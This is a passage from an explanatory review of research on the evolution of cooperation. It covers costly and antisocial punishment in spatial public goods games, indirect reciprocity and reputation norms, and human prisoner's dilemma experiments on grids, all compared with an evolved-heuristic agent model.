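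For any fee, a large enough fine lets punishing cooperators take over. The fine they need, relative to the fee, is smaller when the group is more productive (higher r). At higher r, cooperators can also survive alongside defectors when the fine is small or the fee is high, for example at r = 4.4 with a fine of 0.1 and a fee of 0.3.

Helbing and colleagues got similar results when they rewired nearly all of the square grid's links at random, keeping four neighbours per player. Punishers also displaced other cooperators when groups had 9, 13, 21 or 25 members. Helbing and colleagues expect punishment to fail when everyone interacts with everyone. The lattice therefore matters much more for punishment than it does for reciprocity over 100 rounds.

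But the cluster explanation may be incomplete. In *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) separated whom a player plays, whom it can punish and whom it can copy, which most lattice models keep together. Cooperation was most robust when players played and punished their neighbours but copied from the whole population. It isn't obvious how this fits with the idea that clusters form because players copy their neighbours, though copying from the whole population does remove the competition between neighbours.

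Punishing defectors incur both the fee for punishing and the fine for defecting, so they survive only where fees are tiny. There they live next to punishing cooperators, whose contributions they exploit and whom they help by fining other defectors. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) studied punishing defectors in a population with only cooperators and ordinary defectors. At r = 3.8 and a low fee, moderate fines raised the share of cooperators considerably, but very large fines had no effect. Punishing defectors also fine each other, so a large enough fine eliminates them and leaves the population the same as it would be without punishment. At a fee of 0.01, this happened at a fine of about 3.9.

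### Mutation speeds punishers up, then defeats them

Punishing cooperators depend on clusters, which mutation can break up from the inside, as it did among Ichinose and colleagues' memoryless players. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, let players switch to a random strategy with probability μ instead of copying a neighbour. Their example has r = 3.5 and a fine and fee of 0.6, where punishing cooperators take over completely without mutation:

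| Mutation rate μ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.001 | Punishing cooperators dominate |
| About 0.01 and above | The share of defectors rises quickly, to nearly everyone |
| Close to 1 | All four types are equally common, because nobody copies success |

Larger fines let punishers withstand more mutation, but defectors still spread if mutation is frequent enough. Helbing and colleagues attribute this to frequent mutation making the population resemble a well-mixed one.

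Very rare mutation helps the punishers. Another experiment started with 60% punishing cooperators, 40% cooperators and no defectors. Without mutation, these shares had hardly changed after 10,000 iterations. With a mutation rate of one in a million, which produces only two or three mutants per iteration on the 1,600 by 1,600 grid, punishing cooperators took over quickly. A mutant defector that appears among cooperators spreads, and neighbouring punishers then take over the sites it occupied. The number of defectors rises for a while, then falls as the punishers spread.

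In Tkadlec and colleagues' model of direct reciprocity, occasional defectors likewise protect generous tit-for-tat players by stopping unconditional cooperators from replacing them. In both models, the two kinds of cooperator earn different payoffs only when defectors are present.

The upper limit on mutation is less encouraging for adding fines to the heuristic model. Judging by the worked example of a conditional cooperator, a mutation probability of 0.05 gives about 0.75% of newborns a new type. The heuristic population is highly cooperative at that rate, whereas punishers in Helbing and colleagues' example are close to breaking down. The comparison is rough because it rests on one set of genes and one pair of fee and fine, but it suggests that reciprocity tolerates more mutation than costly punishment does. This is probably because a reciprocator loses payoff to a defector for only one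 round, while a punisher has to keep paying the fee.

### Defectors who fine cooperators

The models so far assume that players fine only defectors. In experiments, some people also pay to punish those who contribute, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In 2011 Rand and Nowak allowed it in a public goods game that players could decline to join. Evolution then favoured antisocial punishment, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation.

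Szolnoki and Perc (2017) studied the question on a lattice in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*. They replaced Helbing and colleagues' punishing defectors, who fine other defectors, with antisocial punishers, who defect and fine all contributors. Fees and fines were the same for both kinds of punisher.

At r = 3.8, where clusters can sustain some cooperation without punishment, antisocial punishers survived only in a very small range of conditions. With a fee of 0.4, punishing cooperators displaced the other cooperators once the fine reached 0.229, and defectors died out above 0.361. At a fine of 0.229, the punisher loses about 1.7 times as much as the defector in each act of punishment. Punishers can still succeed because several of them fine the same defector.

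At r = 3.0, if the grid holds only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, the cooperators lose at every combination of fee and fine. Adding ordinary defectors can rescue them. Near contributors, an antisocial punisher pays fees and an ordinary defector does not, so the ordinary defector earns more and spreads. This is the second-order free-rider problem, but here it hurts the antisocial punishers instead of the punishing cooperators. Punishing cooperators beat the ordinary defectors, so a thin layer of ordinary defectors forms around each cluster of punishing cooperators and moves outwards with it, keeping the antisocial punishers away. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the punishing cooperators replace the ordinary defectors too.

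Szolnoki and Perc placed a large and a small cluster of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers. The large cluster, which had no protective layer, shrank, while the small one was protected by a layer of ordinary defectors and grew until it covered the grid.

Cooperation does better at moderately high fees than at low ones because the layer depends on antisocial punishers having to pay. When fees are low, the three types can replace one another in an endless cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, or antisocial punishers can win outright. When fees are too high relative to fines, defectors win because cooperators who punish lose too much to the fees.

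An earlier study by Rand and others found that antisocial punishment could prevent cooperation from evolving in structured populations too, and that the results depended on the starting mixture. Szolnoki and Perc attribute this to small grids. In one of their own runs, with 640,000 players, punishing cooperators nearly died out before a single cluster formed and took over. On a small grid, that cluster would probably never have formed. The result for well-mixed populations still holds, so a grid protects punishers from antisocial punishment only if players have few, stable partners and the population is large enough.

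### Fining where it counts

Fixed fines may also be wasteful. In a game where players contribute varying amounts, *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) compared strict fines with graduated ones, which grow with a player's shortfall. Strict fines produced more cooperation in spatial populations, and graduated fines produced more in populations without spatial structure.

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, instead made the fine depend on how many group members contributed. Cooperators and defectors shared the lattice with uniform punishers, who always charged the same fine, and norm-responsive punishers, who doubled both fine and fee in any group where at least half the members (three or more of five) contributed. A norm-responsive punisher decides separately for each of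 its five groups. A second version reversed the rule, doubling both only in groups where fewer than half contributed.

With r = 2.5 and a fee of 0.4, defectors stopped dominating at a basic fine of about 0.46 under the first rule and about 0.54 under the second. Lee and colleagues attribute the 15% difference to where punishers impose heavy fines. A heavy fine at the edge of a cooperative area can convert a defector, which makes neighbouring groups more cooperative and triggers heavy fines there too. A heavy fine deep among defectors costs the punisher just as much and usually changes nothing.

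The difference held on larger grids, with other levels of noise in copying, and with rare mutation. It was smaller when the population started in uniform blocks of 20 by 20 players, because the threshold under the second rule fell to 0.51.

Lee and colleagues describe the 15% as a saving over uniform enforcement, which goes further than their simulations show. The 0.54 comes from the reversed rule, and they did not simulate a population in which every punisher was uniform. Uniform punishers did become the main enforcers under the reversed rule, so 0.54 may be close to the fine they would need alone. A lower basic fine also does not necessarily mean lower spending. At a basic fine of 0.46, norm-responsive punishers charge 0.92 in cooperative groups and pay a fee of 0.8 for each fine, twice the basic amount. To show a saving, Lee and colleagues would have to add up all the fees punishers paid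 while eliminating defectors, which they did not measure.

Their fines also can't be compared directly with those in the other models, because they don't divide the fine by four. A basic fine of 0.46 corresponds to 1.84 on Helbing and colleagues' scale.

### Would fines help the evolved heuristics?

These models don't explain why the punishment gene in the heuristic model became so strongly negative. Withholding cooperation benefits the player who does it, so it doesn't need clusters to escape from second-order free-riders. The gene's success also doesn't show that selection would favour costly punishment, a question Cardoso and colleagues left for future work.

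The nearest evidence suggests that agents who can already reciprocate have little use for costly punishment. *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment* (2009) adds it as a third move to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for players who respond to their partner's last move. If cooperating costs more than punishing, the only cooperative equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by switching strategy) is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes withholds cooperation after a defection but never punishes. Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) describes a laboratory version in which the five highest earners among 104 students never used costly punishment.

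Fines could make more difference to agents without memory, which can't retaliate and end up defecting. In the public goods models, punishment sustains cooperation among players without memory because defectors are fined in the same round. A gene for fining a neighbour that has just defected might therefore let memoryless agents deter defection, which requires memory in the present model. With the main payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 0.4 before the division by four, so a fine above 0.4 would outweigh the gain from exploiting a punisher.

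Such an extension would need two changes to the simulation. A punisher surrounded by defectors would have a negative total payoff, so the modeller would have to add a constant to all payoffs, as with the donation game, or switch to the Fermi rule. The grid would probably also have to be much larger than 32 by 32, because punishers may begin as a few scattered survivors, and on a small grid chance could remove them before they form a cluster. Mutation would eventually bring them back, but the rate of 0.05 that suits reciprocity might also keep breaking up the clusters they need.

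## What does indirect reciprocity add?

An agent can retaliate only against a partner it meets again. Under indirect reciprocity, third parties also respond to how an agent behaves, so cooperating can benefit players even if they never meet again. The heuristic model has a gene for this, but neighbours play each other for 100 rounds. They can learn most of what they need from their own games, so reputation probably adds little beyond quicker recovery from accidents.

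### Image scoring

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every player a public score. In each encounter, a random donor can help a random recipient, with cost c and benefit b as in the donation game. Helping raises the donor's score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player inherits a number k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Strategies range from helping everybody, at very low k, to always defecting, at very high k.

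In the first simulation, 100 players began each generation with a score of zero and had 2.5 encounters each on average. The benefit of receiving help was ten times the cost of giving it. After 166 generations everyone had the strategy k = 0, which helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Players almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity can't explain the result. Discrimination was essential, since players who considered only their own score, not the recipient's, cooperated less than 0.1% of the time.

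When one newborn in a thousand received a random strategy, the population went through endless cycles. Indiscriminate helpers spread by drift among discriminators, defectors exploited these helpers, and discriminators later displaced the defectors. Nowak and Sigmund found that in some cases defectors can invade only if they appear rarely enough, because frequent defectors keep indiscriminate helpers scarce. Frequent defectors protect generous tit-for-tat in a similar way in Tkadlec and colleagues' model.

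Image scoring also needs an audience. When about ten players watched each encounter, cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. With only two scores, good and bad, Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation can be stable only if

q > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing the partner's score. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). If the benefit is twice the cost, that means more than three rounds when players know every score, and more than five when they know three quarters of them.

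### Judging why someone refused

Leimar and Hammerstein objected in 2001 that players have no reason to follow the image-scoring rule. Refusing to help a defector saves the cost c but lowers the refuser's score, so other players may later refuse to help the refuser. A player who wants a good score should therefore help defectors too, which lets defectors thrive.

The usual answer is to judge a refusal by who was on the receiving end. Under a standing rule, refusing a player in bad standing does no harm to one's own. The table compares image scoring with two norms of this kind:

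| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring is a first-order norm, which depends only on the act. The other two are second-order norms, which also depend on the recipient's reputation. Third-order norms add the donor's own reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa analysed all the norms up to third order in 2004, assuming that everybody agrees on who is good. Eight norms gave stable cooperation, none of them first-order, and they are known as the leading eight.

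Under all eight norms, helping a good recipient is good, refusing to help one is bad, and a good donor can refuse to help a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. They differ in whether a good reputation goes to a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps one, and a bad donor who refuses to. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two in which the judgment doesn't depend on the donor's current reputation.

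According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), the stability of a norm depends on whether keeping a good reputation pays more in the long run than losing it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a simple version of this condition for agents that learn. Agents that almost always know their partner's reputation can sustain all eight strategies as long as the weight they put on future payoffs exceeds c/b.

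The leading eight norms work poorly when players make mistakes and form their own opinions. If two observers disagree about whether a recipient is bad, they also disagree about whether refusing to help it was justified, so one error can produce further disagreements. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), it is an open question which norms other than image scoring can support cooperation in games with larger groups.

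### The indirect gene as an image score

The indirect gene in the heuristic model is closest to image scoring, because a neighbour's defection against another partner lowers the share of other partners it cooperated with, whatever the reason for the defection. This share covers only the remembered rounds, while an image score accumulates over a lifetime. Observation is also free and perfect, so q is 1.

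The objection to image scoring therefore applies to an agent that relies on this gene alone. Suppose the constant is −50, the indirect gene is 127 and the other genes are zero. This agent cooperates 98% of the time with a neighbour that cooperated with all three others, 85% of the time if it cooperated with two, and 8% of the time if it cooperated with none. In a neighbourhood of such agents, refusing to cooperate with a lone defector gains 0.2 (before the division by four). But three neighbours then cooperate 85% instead of 98% of the time in the next round, so the refuser loses about 0.23, which is more than it gained.

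For the agent from the worked decision, which has a strong direct gene, the same refusal causes a loss of about 0.003. Direct experience outweighs the refusal on the neighbour's record, so agents like this one can retaliate with little reputational penalty.

The difference is even greater when cooperation has to start from a few agents. Two adjacent reciprocators surrounded by defectors cooperate only with each other, so each sees its partner cooperate with nobody else. The agent that relies on the indirect gene would cooperate with that partner 8% of the time, while the one from the worked decision would do so 99% of the time. The pair therefore needs direct reciprocity to start an invasion on the lattice.

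The model cannot represent a true standing rule, because no gene responds to whether a neighbour's other partners deserved to be refused. The payoff gene offers a partial substitute, which Cardoso and colleagues do not discuss. A neighbour that cooperates with three partners and refuses a defector earns 0.5 in that round, or 0.7 if it exploits a cooperator instead. With an indirect gene of 30 and a payoff gene of −100, the agent does not mark the neighbour down for the justified refusal but marks it down 20 points for the exploitation. Both genes evolved with these signs, but the payoff gene is usually too weak to make much difference.

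The indirect gene may be more useful for forgiving accidents. In the worked decision, raising the gene from 40 to 80 would increase the chance of cooperating with a neighbour that defected only against this agent from 0.10 to 0.45, but the chance would stay at 0.024 for a neighbour that defected against everybody. The higher gene would shorten most of the alternation that follows an accidental defection. The gain is small because alternation lowers these agents' payoffs only slightly, and a neighbour that singled out one victim could exploit this leniency.

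### When does reputation beat direct experience?

Researchers usually study direct and indirect reciprocity separately. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* suggests that reputation substitutes for experience when players have too many partners, or too little memory, to keep track of them all. Neither condition holds on the lattice.

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) compares the two in one model. Random pairs from a population of n players repeatedly play the donation game. Each player regards every other player as good or bad, cooperates with the good ones, and sometimes forgives a defection. A player's receptivity λ is the probability that it updates its opinion after watching a game between others. A player with λ = 0 uses direct reciprocity, and one with λ = 1 gives other players' games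 the same weight as its own. Observers misread a move in someone else's game with probability ε.

Let δ be the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. Direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if δ is at least c/b. For indirect reciprocity, δ must be at least

c / (b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2ε)b − c]).

With 50 players and a benefit five times the cost, the threshold for direct reciprocity is 0.2. The threshold for indirect reciprocity is 0.005 without observation errors and 0.019 if observers misread 30% of moves. The two thresholds are equal at an error rate of 40%, and slightly above that, reputation can't sustain cooperation. Values of λ between 0 and 1 never make cooperation possible where both pure forms fail.

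Generous scoring, the stable strategy for indirect reciprocity, is a first-order rule. This is consistent with Ohtsuki and Iwasa because they considered only deterministic rules, whereas generous scoring forgives defectors with some probability. That probability is set so that the cost a player saves by refusing to help exactly equals what the player loses through a worse reputation, so no one gains by departing from the strategy.

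Schmid and colleagues also simulated how strategies evolve. Reputation produced more cooperation when players met only a few times, but direct reciprocity did better over many rounds, even when observers made no mistakes. Their payoff formulas for large populations show why. The table uses a cost of 1, a benefit of 5, endless games, and conditional cooperators who forgive one defection in ten:

| Share of conditional cooperators | Their payoff with direct reciprocity | Their payoff with indirect reciprocity | Defectors' payoff in both cases |
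|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.59 | 2.06 | 0.45 |

Where defectors are common, conditional cooperators often refuse to help them and get a bad reputation for it, so they then refuse to help one another. With these values, conditional cooperators need to make up about 22% of the population before they outperform defectors, compared with 3% under direct reciprocity.

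Indirect reciprocity was also much more sensitive to mutation. Under it, cooperation fell quickly once there was about one mutation per generation, while direct reciprocity was hardly affected. At a mutation probability of 0.05, the heuristic model has 51 mutants per generation. Judging by the worked example, perhaps eight of them change type. If reputation on a lattice were equally fragile, it could not support cooperation by itself at that mutation rate. The comparison is loose, though, because a mutant on a lattice has only four neighbours to disrupt.

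When players could choose between the two kinds of reciprocity, the outcome depended on how often they met and how reliable their information was. An average of 1.4 meetings per pair with 10% errors led to defection. Ten meetings with 0.1% errors favoured reputation, and a thousand meetings with 1% errors favoured direct experience. The heuristic model has 100 error-free meetings, a number between the last two cases, so reputation could play a role. But the advantage of watching others grows with the number of third parties, n − 2, which is 48 in this population and only three on the grid.

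The main model's payoffs are not those of a donation game. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or any mixture of the two can sustain full cooperation in every two-player social dilemma. Outside the donation game, their proof needs strategies that also respond to what the partner's opponent did. The heuristics remember this only indirectly, through its effect on the neighbour's payoff.

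### Reputation on lattices and networks

Reputation can also influence whom agents copy. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, put 1,600 unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square lattice with four neighbours each, or on a small-world network, which has some long-distance links. Agents played the donation game with a cooperation cost of 1. Two neighbours played a more valuable game in the next step if both cooperated, and a less valuable one if either defected.

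An agent's reputation in this model depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate. On average, it falls by 0.2 per step if none do and rises by 0.3 if at least three do. A defector in a cooperative area therefore gains reputation as fast as a cooperator there. Agents copy neighbours under a mixture of two Fermi rules, weighted 80% on the difference in payoff and 20% on the difference in reputation.

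On both networks, everyone ended up cooperating when the benefits in the two games differed by more than about 1.6. With benefits of 2.5 and 1.1 on the lattice, cooperators took over in 938 of 1,000 runs and defectors in the other 62. Giving reputation more weight in copying raised cooperation on both networks, but the difference between the two games mattered more. A second reputation parameter had no visible effect because it multiplies every agent's fitness by the same number, which cancels out when agents choose whom to imitate.

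Zhang and colleagues then let agents mutate to a random strategy at rates from 0.01 to 0.1, with a 30% to 70% chance that the new strategy was cooperation. Cooperation collapsed when mutation was frequent and mostly produced defectors, which broke up clusters from the inside, as in Ichinose and colleagues' model. It stayed high when mutation was rarer or favoured cooperators, though when it favoured cooperators, some of the cooperation came from mutation itself.

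These agents never use a partner's reputation to decide how to treat that partner, so the study does not test indirect reciprocity in Nowak and Sigmund's sense. The heuristic model does the opposite, letting a neighbour's record affect moves but not copying. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) stays closer to the original idea by linking a changing environment to the norms players use to judge one another.

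A fair test on a lattice would give agents both their own experience and a record of their neighbours' games with others, then vary the number of rounds and the reliability of that record. Miyaji and colleagues obtained cooperation in very strong dilemmas with agents that remembered only one round and had no information about reputation, so reputation has little to add in long relationships.

Reputation among neighbours may also fail to support cooperation on a larger scale. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, found that when people belong to several groups, reputation in a smaller group can undermine reputation in a larger one. The heuristic model can't show this conflict because its agents play only with their four neighbours and belong to no larger group.

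## Do people on a lattice behave like the evolved heuristics?

Cardoso and colleagues wanted their model to help explain where human rules of thumb come from. They cite experiments in which people's automatic responses, shaped by daily life, tend to favour cooperation, and they think selection could have formed such responses through genes or culture. They also urge caution in extrapolating from the model. Two of the three researchers, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and Yamir Moreno, had earlier helped run a very large experiment with people on a grid.

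An experiment like that lasts an hour or two and is closest to a single generation of 100 rounds in the model. In both, players arrive with rules that formed earlier, so experiments can test whether people's rules resemble the evolved ones, but not whether selection produced people's rules.

### Three experiments on grids

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put students on small grids to measure how people change their behaviour. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's design as closely as they could, giving each player eight neighbours and setting P equal to S. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a grid with a network on which some players had far more neighbours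 than others.

| Experiment | Players | Network | T, R, P, S | Rounds with fixed neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400, in groups of 16 | 4 × 4 grid, 4 neighbours | 40, 30, 10, 0 cents | 25 | From 70% to about 15% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 13 × 13 grid, 8 neighbours | 10, 7, 0, 0 cents | 47, later 58 | From over 50% to about 20%; later from 32% to about 20% |
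| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 | 25 × 25 grid, 4 neighbours | 10, 7, 0, 0 points | 51 | From about 60% to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 604 | Heterogeneous, 2 to 16 neighbours | 10, 7, 0, 0 points | 51 | From about 60% to about 30% |

In each round, a player chose one move to use with all neighbours, then saw what the neighbours had done and earned. All the grids had joined edges.

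Each study also had a control in which players got new neighbours every round. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 240 students kept their neighbours and 160 did not, and cooperation declined in much the same way in both groups. According to *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, players in both groups also changed their strategies in the same way. The other two controls are weaker evidence because the same people had already played with fixed neighbours and seen cooperation fail. In Grujić and colleagues' control, cooperation stayed near 20% from the first round.

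When Grujić and colleagues simulated Nowak and May's copy-the-best rule on a 13 by 13 grid with the payoffs from their own experiment, cooperation ended up either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the start, and never at the level they saw in people. The cooperation curve on the heterogeneous network was almost identical to the grid's, although much of the theory predicts that such a network should help cooperation more.

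The evolved heuristics don't predict the decline either. At a mutation probability of 0.05, the evolved agents cooperate most of the time throughout their lives. People on grids also start out fairly cooperative, but then mostly stop cooperating.

### People respond to moves more than to earnings

If people copied successful neighbours, cooperators could form clusters and spread, as in Nowak and May's model. The students in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment seemed to copy in this way. At the start, 62% of their choices matched those of a player who always copies the highest earner in the neighbourhood. The share that didn't match fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to roughly 15% by the last round. Players were also more likely to switch moves when a neighbour who had used the other move was further ahead in earnings.

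With only two possible moves, though, many choices will match the best earner's by accident. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, using data from all three grids. Between 63% and 76% of moves matched the previous move of the neighbourhood's highest earner. They kept each player's sequence of moves but shuffled the players' positions on the grid a thousand times, so no player could have been reacting to their new neighbours. The number of matches stayed about the same. They also found no significant support for pairwise-comparison rules such as the Fermi rule.

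Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had similarly concluded that the payoff differences players saw around them did not predict their next move. As late as 2020, Grujić and Lenaerts wrote in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that there was little or no evidence that people copy more successful opponents in such games.

Evolved agents also mostly ignore their neighbours' earnings when they choose a move, but the model's copying step depends on earnings. The experiments count against that step if it represents people learning from their neighbours during their lives, but they provide little evidence about it if it represents reproduction or culture passing slowly from one generation to the next.

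### Moody conditional cooperation

What players did respond to was how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues found that this response depended on the player's own last move, and called the pattern moody conditional cooperation:

- Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the second run with fixed neighbours, they were more likely than not to continue if at least three of the eight had.
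- Players who had just defected seldom cooperated in the next round, and if anything did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

The 2014 comparison found this pattern in all three experiments. In the 2010 study, the response to cooperative neighbours disappeared in the control, where players were unlikely to meet the same people again, so rewarding or punishing them would have been pointless. Grujić and colleagues therefore see the response as a form of direct reciprocity.

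In the first run, 125 of the 169 players were conditional cooperators, 41 always or mostly defected, and 3 always or mostly cooperated. In the second run, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. By contrast, at a mutation probability of 0.05, about 90% of evolved agents cooperate with a steady cooperator. These figures are not directly comparable, because Grujić and colleagues classified people by their moves and Cardoso and colleagues classified agents by their genes. Even so, the human population clearly had far more defectors.

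The studies differ on why cooperation keeps falling. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that a few conditional cooperators become defectors in each round. Grujić and colleagues compared the first and last 20 rounds of their runs and found almost no change in how players responded, which suggests that the mixture of types was enough to bring cooperation down.

That mixture may also explain why the shape of the network made no difference. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then confirmed this prediction.

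Heuristic agents can't be moody in this sense, because none of their genes refers to their own last move. One extra gene would give them most of the pattern. Suppose an agent's constant is −120 and it adds 80 to its score if it cooperated in the last round and another 80 if its neighbour did:

| The agent's last move | Chance of cooperating if the neighbour defected | Chance of cooperating if the neighbour cooperated |
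|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 12% | 88% |
| Defected | Under 1% | 12% |

A gene like this can't produce the slight reversal after a defection, because the score is only the sum of its terms. To produce it, the model would need a gene that applies only when both players cooperated.

Other simulations suggest that selection can produce moodiness when genes allow it. Iliopoulos and colleagues gave their agents a separate gene for each outcome of the previous round. The agents evolved a strong response to their partner's last move after cooperating and a slightly reversed one after defecting, much as in people. The missing gene may therefore be the main reason the model does not reproduce the human rule, and it would be easy to add.

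### One move for all neighbours

People in these experiments also had to treat all their neighbours alike, whereas the model's heuristic agents decide separately for each neighbour. This difference probably affects cooperation more than the missing gene does. It made the game closer to a public goods game, and a player who retaliated against one defector also hurt every cooperating neighbour.

This lets defection spread. When a player on a four-neighbour grid defects once, four people see it. If each of them becomes more than 25 percentage points more likely to defect in the next round, one defection causes more than one new defection on average, and defection grows. With eight neighbours, the threshold is 12.5 points. In the heuristic model, an accidental defection directly affects only the two agents involved.

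Experiments with small groups fit this explanation. In one described in the 2014 comparison, people played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of two to five. Pairs cooperated more as the game went on, while groups of three or more did not, and their size made no further difference. In a pair, retaliation affects only the partner who defected, as it does on each link in the heuristic model.

Games that measured how people treated particular others also provide evidence of reciprocity. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities and found both direct and indirect reciprocity in 53,876 ratings and transfers.

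The low cooperation on grids is weak evidence against the evolved heuristics because these experiments did not allow the behaviour that sustains cooperation in the model.

### When fixed neighbours help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had failed because cooperating was not valuable enough. In theory, networks favour cooperation among players with unconditional strategies if b/c > k, where b is the benefit to each neighbour, c is the cost per neighbour and k is the number of neighbours. To test this, they arranged players on rings, each with the same number of neighbours on either side. A cooperator paid 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour a benefit of b.

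In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds. It combined 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (k) with benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6, and ran four sessions of each combination. When b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game and cooperators formed clusters. Otherwise cooperation kept falling, and in the last round it was no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was below k. When the players were shuffled, cooperation declined even if b/c was above k.

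For games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues use a generalised ratio,

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. It can also be calculated for the heuristic model and for a later experiment by Li, Jusup and colleagues (2017), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*:

| Game | Ratio | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
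|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 6 | 2 | Stayed high |
| Li and colleagues, without punishment | 2 | 2 | Rose slowly after ten rounds |
| Heuristic model's payoffs | 2.33 | 4 | High with memory, low without |

Cooperation fell on the grid of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues even though the grid met the condition. Rand and colleagues object that there was only one run on each network and that the players, high-school students aged 17 and 18, may have experimented more than older people. Conversely, the payoffs of Li and colleagues amount to a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, which is exactly on the threshold, yet fixed neighbours still increased cooperation greatly. The median player cooperated in 38% of rounds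 with fixed neighbours and in 4% without them. The condition is thus a useful guide to how people behave, but not a sharp boundary.

Why the condition works is also unclear, since its derivation assumes that people copy successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues offer another explanation. When b/c exceeds k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the full cost of cooperating, so people who cooperate as long as they end up no worse off than if everyone defected would keep cooperating in small clusters. This would be a kind of conditional cooperation, with a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

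The heuristic model's payoffs fall well short of the condition, and agents without memory evolve to defect. Agents with memory cooperate anyway because they can respond to each neighbour separately. If the condition applies to people, cooperation would probably decline in a human experiment with the same payoffs and grid in which each player makes one move for all neighbours.

### How often people explore

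Mutants can break up clusters of cooperators, and so can people who switch to a move that none of their neighbours is using. Traulsen and colleagues measured this behaviour, called exploration, and found rates far higher than most models assume. According to *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the study, exploration kept neighbourhoods from sustaining cooperation for as long as an experiment can run.

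Rand and colleagues also measured exploration in their online games. The table's last column gives the score at which a heuristic agent would cooperate as often as these players did.

| Player's situation | Experiment | Chance of switching | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among cooperators | Traulsen and colleagues | 28% | 19 |
| Cooperator among cooperators | Rand and colleagues, b/c at most k | 14.1% | 36 |
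| Cooperator among cooperators | Rand and colleagues, b/c above k | 5.1% | 58 |
| Defector among defectors | Traulsen and colleagues | 25% | −22 |
| Defector among defectors | Rand and colleagues, b/c at most k | 15.7% | −34 |
| Defector among defectors | Rand and colleagues, b/c above k | 17.4% | −31 |

The conditional cooperator from the worked decision scores 128 with a steady cooperator and −74 with a steady defector, so people are much less consistent than the evolved agents. Cooperators were rarely surrounded by other cooperators, so the 28% rests on only 45 decisions and is uncertain.

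Exploration corresponds more closely to the randomness in each decision than to mutation in the model. An exploring player may change back in the next round, whereas a mutation changes a rule for life and passes to the agent's offspring, so these rates are not comparable with the model's mutation probability.

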